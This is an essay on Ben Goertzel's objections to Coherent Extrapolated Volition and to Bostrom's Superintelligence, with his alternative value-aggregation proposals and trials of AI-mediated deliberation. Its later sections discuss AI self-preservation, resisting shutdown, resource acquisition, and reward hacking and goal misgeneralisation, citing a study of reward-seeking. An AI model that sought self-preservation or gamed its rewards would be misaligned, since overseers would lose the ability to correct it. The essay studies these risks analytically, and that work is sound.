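# Ben Goertzel's critique of Bostrom and his alternatives to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

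## Coherent Extrapolated Volition and Goertzel's objections to it

Ben Goertzel researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with general abilities at or above the human level. For more than two decades he has argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about how people should choose the values of a superintelligence (an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field) and how dangerous it would be. The argument over values starts from Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but only where those wishes agree. Goertzel thinks this is the wrong target and has proposed two alternatives that stay closer to the values people already hold.

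Goertzel has spent his career trying to build AGI. In 2000 he was running Webmind, a New York company that pursued AGI alongside commercial software, when Yudkowsky came to urge him to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel's reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts the visit. He went on to the open-source project OpenCog, and his team now works on a system called Hyperon. In the 2000s he was also head of research for a time at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for AI. By his account he left in friendly disagreement over fundamentals.

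In 2000, Yudkowsky led the founding of what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. In his review essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) remembers him as more excited than frightened in the early days. Over the years, Yudkowsky came to take two difficulties more seriously: defining "friendly", and getting an AI to keep friendly goals as it becomes vastly more intelligent. CEV addresses the first difficulty.

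Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and brought many of the same concerns to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Goertzel recalls organising the AGI-Impacts conference with him at Oxford in December 2012. That conference was paired with another, AGI-12, whose announcement Goertzel signed as chair. But Müller, in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, names himself and Bostrom as the academic organisers of AGI-Impacts.

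### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky (2004) begins *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not help him, and he uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out, from a model of their mind, what they would choose under better conditions.

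Yudkowsky states the conditions in a sentence he calls poetic. "If we knew more" covers mistakes of fact like Fred's. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simple one after another week's thought. "Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how people influence one another, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

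The most controversial clause is "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky explains it with a darker story. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that this reason is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope will probably grow stronger over time. If the hatred faded, Fred would reject the plan and look back on it with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

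The remaining clauses concern humanity as a whole. The AI acts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so it leaves options open when it cannot predict what people would come to want. It also acts only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The last two clauses apply the method to itself. People's own wishes determine which of their desires should count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity wants.

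Three rough measures limit how far the AI should trust its result. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once the wish was explained. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. All three weaken the case for action, and do so faster when the AI would push humanity towards something than when it would hold humanity back.

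Bostrom discusses the proposal sympathetically in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. He observes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers and that earlier societies accepted slavery and public torture. Today's values probably contain grave errors too, and an AI that locked in those values would also lock in the errors. He would rather give the AI a procedure for finding values than a finished list, and CEV is his main example. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, also reads him as treating CEV as a major option.

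Bostrom also considers "moral rightness", a proposal to build an AI that finds out what is objectively right and does it. This would spare the designers some of CEV's awkward choices, such as whose wishes to include. But it might also kill everyone. If pleasure were all that mattered, the right act could be to turn the universe, people included, into machinery for producing pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for living beings. Häggström shares this preference but cannot reconcile it with Bostrom's claim to place great weight on morality.

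Yudkowsky has since narrowed the role he sees for CEV. A later article on the AI alignment website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as the ideal task for a superintelligence that its makers can aim with extreme confidence, but far too hard for a first attempt.

### Goertzel's objections

Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, recasts the story of Fred and Steve as one about marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI examines his mind and finds that she reminds him of his mother and that the rest is rationalisation. Fred believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to outgrow lust. If the unconscious attraction faded, he would repudiate the marriage in disgust. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition therefore does not include marrying Susie. Goertzel would be "extremely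 wary" of any being that extrapolated him like this and then imposed the result as what he really wanted, and he supposes that most people would feel the same. He uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person chooses, so in his sense Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

Changing the example from a killing to a marriage works because it removes the victim. Steve and everyone who would rather not live among murderers also have wishes, so a procedure that consults all of humanity would block the killing however it interpreted Fred's inner life. In the marriage example, the only conflict is between Fred's present self and his idealised self.

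The diamond example does not resolve this objection. People usually want others to correct their factual mistakes, but that is short-distance extrapolation, and Yudkowsky classes the Steve case as medium-distance. He agrees with Goertzel about dealings between humans. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand, because people extrapolate one another badly and meddle too readily. He does not extend this rule to a powerful AI, since in his view a genie that grants a fatal wish at its owner's insistence has done something close to murder.

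A better reply is that the AI acts on wishes that humanity broadly shares, and billions of idealised people seem unlikely to unite to stop Fred's wedding. They would more likely agree to let people choose their own spouses. Yudkowsky expects CEV to produce a small set of background rules and not to manage individual lives, but he deliberately keeps that expectation out of the initial dynamic because it is a guess. When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, pressed him about coercion, he granted that CEV could in theory do terrible things. He suggested a "Last Judge" as a check, one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could refuse it. The wedding is therefore a poor example of what CEV would do, but Goertzel is right that CEV could override an individual's refusal.

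Even if Fred consented, it would be unclear which future Fred to consult. Goertzel points out that a man with inconsistent traits could become many different people, depending on his surroundings and on chaotic processes in his own mind, and that the present Fred might not accept all of them as himself. If the extrapolated Fred is defined as an average of these people, the answer can depend on the kind of average used. For example, if six of ten future Freds mildly regret the marriage and four treasure it, a simple count goes against the wedding, but weighting by strength of feeling may favour it.

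Yudkowsky can avoid averaging the possible Freds. He calls for a young AI that finds too much disagreement among them, or "spread", to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. But somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough and how to weigh intensity against numbers, and Yudkowsky describes his own measures as ad hoc. He hopes the procedure will repair its own starting definition, yet he admits that different reasonable starting points may lead to different final definitions, and says he can accept that if each makes a good place to live. The objection that the result depends on the settings therefore stands. Goertzel's own proposal also has many adjustable settings, which he counts as a feature. He finds the dependence more disturbing in CEV because a weighting there can decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

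Goertzel has similar doubts about humanity as a whole. He sees no guarantee that everyone's extrapolated wishes would converge. Even if they did, the result might be far from anything that anyone now believes or wants, despite a consistent compromise existing closer to present views. He also wonders whether a mind free of all its irrationalities would still be recognisably human.

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect convergence. Many disagreements rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. The hatreds of rival groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. These are reasonable guesses, but he offers no evidence of how much agreement they would produce. He relies more on the rule that the AI must never force agreement. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should fail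 visibly and safely. If people agree on only some things, the AI could act where they agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might object to an AI that turns people into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the former and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

On this reply, a failure to converge would make CEV useless rather than dangerous. I would be wrong to call the matter closed, however,

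 because the designers may try again. Arbital's account treats a total lack of coherence as a sign that they picked a silly definition of volition, and the 2004 essay lets them test more than one. With enough attempts, agreement could reflect the choice of definition more than anything humanity wants. Yudkowsky sees the risk, and would allow only a small search with a Last Judge at the end of it.

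Goertzel and Yudkowsky differ on how recognisable the result should be to people alive now. Yudkowsky assumes that something in a good future would horrify them, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified the America of 1800, including most abolitionists, so strangeness alone does not prove an error. He does limit how far the AI may act on values that people today cannot understand. If remote future selves prized cheesecake for reasons that nobody today could follow, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with them. Later in the same essay, though, he says the initial dynamic may omit the rules behind this caution, so Goertzel's worry about an alien result still has some force.

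Goertzel also has an "uneasy feeling" that CEV bypasses an essential process, in which people outgrow their illusions by living through them. Part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way, and an AI that reached this conclusion first and arranged the world to match would take that discovery away from him. Goertzel wants an AI whose values evolve along with humanity's, and he accepts that such an AI would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

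Yudkowsky shares more of this feeling than Goertzel's post suggests. His list of ways to help Fred with the boxes includes letting Fred choose wrongly so that he learns to be careful. When Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself without an outside fix, Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to give humanity breathing space to grow up. He compares CEV to emergency first aid and expects direct voting to take over as people become wiser. He would even have the AI keep its reasoning to itself so that people continue to invent their own philosophies. Goertzel's objection has little force against a CEV that stops at first aid. But the initial procedure does not set that limit, and Fred cannot argue with the AI's reasoning if it never explains it.

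Goertzel's last objection comes from his experiments with PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks), a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. He began with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes he ended with a set very different from the original, even though there was a consistent set fairly close to the original. The same thing could happen to a man who trusts a witness whose testimony contradicts three of his opinions. He could restore consistency just by no longer trusting her, but if he starts by revising his opinions to fit her testimony, he ends up changing all three.

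Goertzel gives no figures for these experiments and grants that the procedure is not exactly CEV. CEV also isn't meant to stay near its starting point, since someone who learns a great deal may rightly end up far from where they began. But the two procedures are similar enough for the experiments to be relevant. Yudkowsky describes a wiser self who redefines wisdom for the next round, while the AI keeps track of the growing distance. If the wishes fail to cohere, he would let the AI try a different order of evaluation, which makes sense only if the order can change the result. The PLN experiments give a concrete reason to expect CEV's outcome to depend on the path, though they do not show that CEV would go astray.

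Goertzel concedes that Coherent Aggregated Volition, his proposal to look for a consistent set of values near those people now hold, is not provably safe. He doubts that CEV would be either, even if someone managed to formalise and build it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that a guarantee is out of reach because a proof would probably need major advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have long struggled to supply. It might also need a formal model of the physical world in which the AI acts. They aim instead to make a friendly AI significantly more likely than an unfriendly one.

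## Goertzel's replacements: aggregating and blending the values people have

### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Under Goertzel's 2010 proposal, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), designers would start from people's current goals and beliefs and look for a single set that an AI could adopt on everyone's behalf. He calls such a set a "gobs" (goal and belief set). He keeps goals and beliefs together because what a goal means in practice depends on what a person believes. For example, two parents may both want to protect their children from harm but make opposite choices about vaccines because only one thinks they are dangerous, and a program that recorded only the parents' goals would count them as agreeing.

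A gobs need not be consistent, and a person can hold several to different degrees. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* also calls for a "gobs metric", a rule for measuring how different two gobses are. Goertzel expects people to disagree less about this metric than about their values.

CAV is then a search for the gobs that does best on four criteria:

- logical consistency
- compactness, which favours a few general rules over a long list of exceptions
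- average similarity to the gobses in the population
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs

Evidence is only one criterion among four because Goertzel wants a bias towards factual correctness, not a strict rule. He thinks it is hard to predict how someone who has built their goals around a mistake would react to the truth, especially as their reaction would depend on the people around them.

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to give each one a weight and add them up:

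score = a × consistency + b × compactness + c × average similarity + d × evidence

Goertzel does not commit to this formula. Designers could instead look for a Pareto optimum, a gobs that they cannot improve on one criterion without making it worse on another. There are usually many, so somebody would still have to choose one. He also leaves open how to average, which logic to use for testing consistency, how to measure evidence, which model of computation to use for measuring compactness, and which search algorithm to run.

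He gives no worked examples, but an invented one shows how much the averaging rule matters. Suppose ten people disagree about a policy on a scale from 0 to 10. Seven want 0 and three want 10. If the AI minimises the total distance between its choice and everyone's views, it picks 0, and the three get nothing. If it minimises the total of the squared distances, it picks the mean, 3, which none of them wanted. If it minimises the largest distance from any one person, it picks 5, and it would still pick 5 if nine people wanted 0 and one wanted 10. Goertzel mentions averages that raise each quantity to some power. Minimising such an average of these distances gives 0 for a power of 1, 3 for a power of 2, and answers closer to 5 for higher powers.

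Goertzel calls this freedom "a feature not a bug". He presents CAV as a method that thoughtful people or AGIs could use to produce a family of goal systems, and he expects different groups to argue about the settings. Developers could build several AIs with different settings. But people who disagree about values would then disagree about settings. In the example, the seven would argue for minimising the total distance and the three for minimising the largest. Later proposals have the same gap. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) makes the "will of humanity" the target for AI, which also requires a function that turns many people's judgments into one decision, but it takes no firm position on which function is right.

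The choice of settings would matter less if people's values were similar. In a reply to a reader, Goertzel wrote that common human gobses are very similar compared with all other possible gobses. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that people build their different moral codes on a shared human core. These claims could both be true, since people may be similar compared with all possible minds and still disagree about abortion. An AI acting for everyone would face such questions.

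### When the majority contradicts itself

Combining views is harder when the questions are logically connected. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. He is liable only if the contract forbade a certain act (p) and he did it (q). Judge 1 says yes to both and finds him liable. Judge 2 thinks that the contract forbade the act but that he did not do it. Judge 3 thinks that he did it but that the contract allowed it. Majorities say yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q". These majority answers contradict each other even though each judge's own answers are consistent.

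The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* takes this case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups can combine their answers to connected questions, and belief merging is a closely related field in computer science. One method from these fields resembles CAV. For each consistent set of answers, it adds up the number of answers that differ from each judge's, then picks the set with the smallest total.

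| Candidate (p, q, "p and q") | Distance from judge 1 | Distance from judge 2 | Distance from judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes-no-no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no-yes-no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no-no-no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| yes-yes-no (inconsistent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Three consistent candidates tie at a total distance of 4. A different average would not separate them, because each matches one judge exactly and is 2 away from the other two. CAV would have to choose among them by its other criteria, such as how well each fits any strong evidence that the defendant did the act. The contradictory majority view is closer to the judges than any consistent verdict, so CAV could select it if the weight on consistency were low enough.

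A different metric would also break the tie. Duddy and Piggins, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, object that counting answers can count one disagreement twice. If two judges both accept q, a disagreement about p forces them to disagree about "p and q" too. Duddy and Piggins would count the smallest number of logically coherent steps from one set of answers to another. By that measure yes-yes-yes has a total of 2 and its two rivals have 3 each, so the court would find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges did not. People may differ less about metrics than about values, as Goertzel claims, but a technical disagreement about the metric can still change the verdict.

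Dietrich and List proved that, for questions connected like the court's, only a dictatorship (a rule that always copies one person) meets four modest conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions, return a complete and consistent result, respect unanimous answers, and settle each question using only people's answers to that question. Distance-based methods such as CAV avoid dictatorship by giving up the last condition, but that makes them easier to manipulate. On the ten-point scale, someone who wants 5 could claim to want 10 to pull the mean up.

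In 2010 Goertzel thought that a simple prototype of CAV was already feasible, using either agents controlled by OpenCog or simpler agents that state their goals and beliefs in formal logic. Nobody appears to have published one, though much of the theory already existed. By 2002 Konieczny and Pino Pérez had defined merging rules that return a consistent result close to the inputs, and such rules can combine goals as well as beliefs. A small prototype would need to add compactness and evidence to them. A large one would be much harder, since the distance-based method takes a lot of computation even without those additions. It would also need data on what everyone wants and believes, which Goertzel hoped brain scanning might supply within a few decades.

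### Coherent Blended Volition

By 2012 Goertzel had a more practical plan. Goertzel and Pitt noticed that readers could easily misread "aggregated" as "averaged". The mistake is understandable, because average similarity is one of CAV's criteria and some settings do produce a mean. They renamed the idea Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), after Fauconnier and Turner's theory of conceptual blending, which holds that people form a new concept by selecting key parts of existing ones and combining them into a whole with its own character. A houseboat, for example, has the living quarters of a house and the hull of a boat, but it is not halfway between the two.

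Goertzel and Pitt turn to Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems* for a way to blend moral views. The book describes a method that helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. People from opposing sides work through possible futures together in great detail. They get to know one another, and discussing concrete situations draws them away from abstract positions. They may also reach ideas that neither side would have reached alone.

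*Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox, 2015) builds on their paper and gives a classroom example of such an idea. The philosopher Michael Sandel asked students whether a doctor should sacrifice one healthy patient to save four others who each need an organ. One student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, and saving the other three. Cox thinks teachers should encourage this kind of answer, because it changes the problem instead of picking a side.

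Goertzel and Pitt want people across humanity to have discussions like this online. They complain that people on the internet mostly meet others who agree with them and exchange very short messages. They would prefer long, well-moderated exchanges between people with radically different views. Another option is the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in further rounds. With an AGI as facilitator, far more people could take part. But the discussion is supposed to supply goals for the first powerful AGIs, so a weaker system would have to run it.

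The main difference from CEV is that people, rather than a program, do the extrapolating. In a good discussion they learn facts, think longer and influence one another, much as Yudkowsky wants his AI to imagine them doing. Fred could hear the case against marrying Susie and answer it. Goertzel and Pitt also think good tools for discussion would be much easier to build than software that extrapolates humanity's wishes.

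People deliberate slowly, though. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over how the United States allocates kidneys for transplant. In the early 2000s the system considered time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. Critics asked whether it was fair to older people and to different demographic groups, and whether it allowed for medical urgency. Public consultations led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years for one medical procedure in one country.

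### Shared cruelty and the power to refuse

Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference between CEV and CAV with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV would drop the desire to kill because Bob himself wants to be nonviolent, while CAV would drop it because few people share it and it does not fit the most compact and consistent account of human values.

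CAV protects the Martians only because Bob is unusual. Suppose most people wanted to kill them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that minimising total distance gives the same result as majority rule whenever the majority view is consistent. Similarity would therefore favour the killing, and the other criteria would have to prevent it. They might do so if people hated Martians because of an unfounded belief that Martians were planning an attack, or if people also believed that killing innocent beings is wrong, which conflicts with wanting to kill Martians. But people could remove that conflict by making an exception for Martians. Compactness counts against exceptions, but it might not exclude this one, because "only humans matter" is also a short rule.

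Goertzel suggests a variant of CAV that uses only the views people hold in a reflective frame of mind. This would exclude views held in rage but not calm prejudice. A cruel view would survive if most people held it, it rested on no factual mistake, and it conflicted with nothing else they believed. The Martians' own wishes would count only if the designers included Martians in the population.

Under CEV, the majority's better aspirations could still condemn the killing, as Bob's do, but CEV would allow it if people's idealised selves approved. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even humanity's extrapolated wishes could override. It argues that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. For the same reason, the floor might not save the Martians, since people could carry out a lawful and openly declared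 extermination honestly and competently.

CBV offers a different protection, because people must accept the blend. How much this protects them depends on which of Goertzel and Pitt's two wordings one follows. In one passage, they say a blend is broadly acceptable only if the parties agree "to some extent" that it includes enough of their views. In another, they say everybody has to agree. If everybody must agree, each person has a veto. Martians who took part could refuse a blend that allowed people to kill them, but people who hated Martians could also refuse a blend that protected them. By the same rule, a slaveholder could have blocked abolition. Goertzel and Pitt accept that people will sometimes have to agree to disagree, but this does not tell an AI what to do when they do.

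If broad acceptance is enough, no single person can block the result. But somebody must then decide how broad the acceptance has to be, and a small minority may lose its protection. I think this reading is more workable, but it gives CBV an adjustable setting much like those of CAV.

People may also accept a blend because they have little choice. Cox grants that negotiation might not stop a much stronger party from dictating terms, as the Athenians did to the people of Melos. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) warns of another risk, that a person or an AI could use money, rhetoric or hacking to manipulate a poorly protected alignment target.

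### Trials of AI-assisted deliberation

Language models can now do some of the moderating that Goertzel and Pitt hoped an AGI would do. The best-known trial used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to find common ground between people who disagree.

Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best statements. The members then ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements, and the members voted again. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

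The simulated election resembles CAV on a small scale, since a program looks for the statement that best fits everyone's views. In an earlier version, the researchers tried several averaging rules, ranging from one that counted everyone's preferences equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied person's. Tessler and colleagues explain that such rules assume strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings avoid that assumption. The rounds of criticism and voting are closer to CBV, because people can object to what the program writes.

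*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the experiment's 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements. Groups were less divided after the discussion. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The researchers replicated their findings in a demographically representative sample of the UK.

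These results are encouraging for CBV, but they do not show that its acceptance condition can be met. A person can prefer one statement to another without finding enough of their own view in either. The groups were also small, discussed one question at a time, and did not have to live with the result.

Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not test real AI output, so good experiences might change their minds. But if the sceptics did stay away, it would be hard to say that everyone had accepted the blend.

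*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not want to steer deliberation towards consensus. The objection also applies to CBV if the moderator's job is to produce a blend, because people with good reasons to hold out would then look like obstacles.

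Organisers also shape the result. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and identified several shared but seldom stated assumptions behind the project. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

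A newer proposal, *Habermolt* (2026), would have AI representatives deliberate for people, because even with a fast AI mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the debate develops. Goertzel and Pitt had considered something similar, in which an AI settles routine questions using a profile of each person's beliefs and people can always step in on contentious ones. Using representatives could make deliberation possible for billions of people. But a representative that meets a new argument has to predict how the person it represents would respond, and CBV was supposed to leave that kind of extrapolation to people.

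## Goertzel's case against Bostrom's Superintelligence

In his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Goertzel attacks Bostrom's account of the danger. He does not discuss the chapter on choosing an AI's values, so CEV never comes up.

### What Goertzel accepts

Goertzel sums up the position he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in six steps:

1. Superintelligence is very probably possible.
2. A likely route to it is a machine that improves itself.
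3. People will find it very hard to predict what such a machine becomes.
4. If people give a human-level AGI friendly goals and let it modify itself freely, it will probably stop pursuing those goals.
5. It will most likely end up with goals far from human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race, because the AI might care about people no more than builders care about the ants on a construction site.

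Goertzel tends to agree with steps 1 to 4, partly agrees with step 5 and largely rejects step 6. He expects superintelligence to arrive much less than 16 years after human-level AGI, so he accepts that AI could become extremely powerful.

Step 4 fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake), because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. On that view, the main danger is an AI that starts with the wrong goals and keeps them. Goertzel expects the goals to change, and this does not alarm him much.

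Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom moves from "possible" to "probable" without an argument. He had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In that essay, he used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of safety will very probably end the human race. He listed Bostrom then among the thinkers who did not accept this claim, but by 2015 he thought Bostrom was hinting at it. One chapter of *Superintelligence* is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thinks it shows only that doom is plausible, and no chapter asks whether the default is utopia.

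Goertzel's complaint about tone is fair, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on extinction being probable. Even a modest chance of it could justify expensive precautions, and Goertzel acknowledges that Bostrom might say this.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, conceded part of the complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. Goertzel had a strong intuition that his OpenCog system would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he acknowledged in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that he could fully defend only the claim that it might. Bostrom does not appear to have answered the 2015 review directly, though some of his other work bears on its arguments.

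### Which goals would a superintelligence have?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Goertzel objects to the words "in principle". He notes that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but that nobody worries about this. He instead proposed to Muehlhauser an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence.

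Goertzel and Muehlhauser's test case was a superintelligence whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal. Muehlhauser asked what he meant, since doing so would be perfectly intelligent for a machine with that goal. Goertzel's rough answer was that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to arrive at such a goal if it could interact freely with the world and revise its goals in the light of experience. He also suggested that, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, a real system would run partly on other processes, which could make it drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal.

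Bostrom's thesis is weaker than Goertzel suggests. Bostrom says it concerns logical possibility, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He uses the thesis to block the inference that a very intelligent AI must also be benevolent. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* supports it with human examples, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, though they cannot show what AIs will want. Goertzel would have to show both that intelligence shapes goals and that it shapes them in humanity's favour, because a superintelligence might give up Mickey Mouse for mathematics and still not value people.

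Bostrom expects trouble from AIs with many different goals because of the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better if they had more computers and nobody switched them off. Bostrom says such means help with a "wide range" of goals, but Goertzel replies that this could mean 90% of them or 0.01%. He adds that even if survival would help many agents, it does not follow that many will seek it, unless something like natural selection has favoured those that do. Muehlhauser answers that planning is enough, because a system that works out how to reach its goal will notice what would stop it. That is a good answer for AIs that plan ahead for lasting goals, but nobody knows what proportion of the AIs that people build will be like that.

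Goertzel also argues that self-preservation could be a handicap. Suppose system A can build any successor, while system B will build only successors that continue its own identity. A has more designs to choose from, so it should outcompete B. A system that will build only successors with its exact goals should have the same disadvantage.

Bostrom had already granted part of this. He wrote that software that can copy itself and swap memories need not care about any particular copy, so long as its goals survive. He also listed cases in which an agent would change its goals. For example, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others would trust it in a deal.

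The winners in Goertzel's competition are systems that care only about creating the most powerful successors. This gives people little comfort, because nothing in the competition favours kindness and the competing systems could use the land and energy that people need. Goertzel doubts that such a competition will happen, but without it he loses this reason for thinking that self-preserving AIs would lose out.

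Goertzel is more convincing when he argues that real AGIs will not be random draws from the space of possible minds. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. He recalls her saying that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, then raise it with care. She then fell back on the argument "better safe than sorry".

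This answers Salamon's argument, but Bostrom does not rely on random minds. *The Superintelligent Will* lists the designers' intentions and inheritance from a human template among the ways to predict an AI's goals. The harder problem is that training can produce a goal that is neither random nor the one intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both did well in training. An AGI with caring teachers could similarly learn to win their approval rather than to care about people.

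### Rewards and open-ended intelligence

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. In his example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If it is forbidden to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel agrees that no short formula captures human values, but he sees perverse instantiation as a fault of AIs that maximise a reward or some other fixed measure of success. In his view, an AI that absorbed values by living among people would have no such formula to misread, although it could still learn the wrong lessons.

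Goertzel bases this reply on a different idea of intelligence, which he takes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. Their 2015 paper on "open-ended intelligence" describes intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts reach higher and higher levels of coordination without anyone setting a goal in advance. Their examples include evolution, brain development, and beehives. Goertzel compares this to childhood, when people get better at obtaining what they want but also come to want different things. He expects an AGI to develop in the same way, with its original goals as scaffolding that it later leaves behind.

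If Goertzel is right, a superintelligence is unlikely to keep making paperclips forever, but it could also outgrow friendly goals. Weinbaum says that an agent's goals and abilities shape each other as they develop, but that is not enough to predict what the goals will be. Goertzel himself calls natural selection, his main example of an open-ended process, extremely cruel and wasteful.

Developers train today's leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This does not necessarily produce a reward-maximiser, since a model could learn to write good code without representing the score. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models had learned to aim for high scores from the grader.

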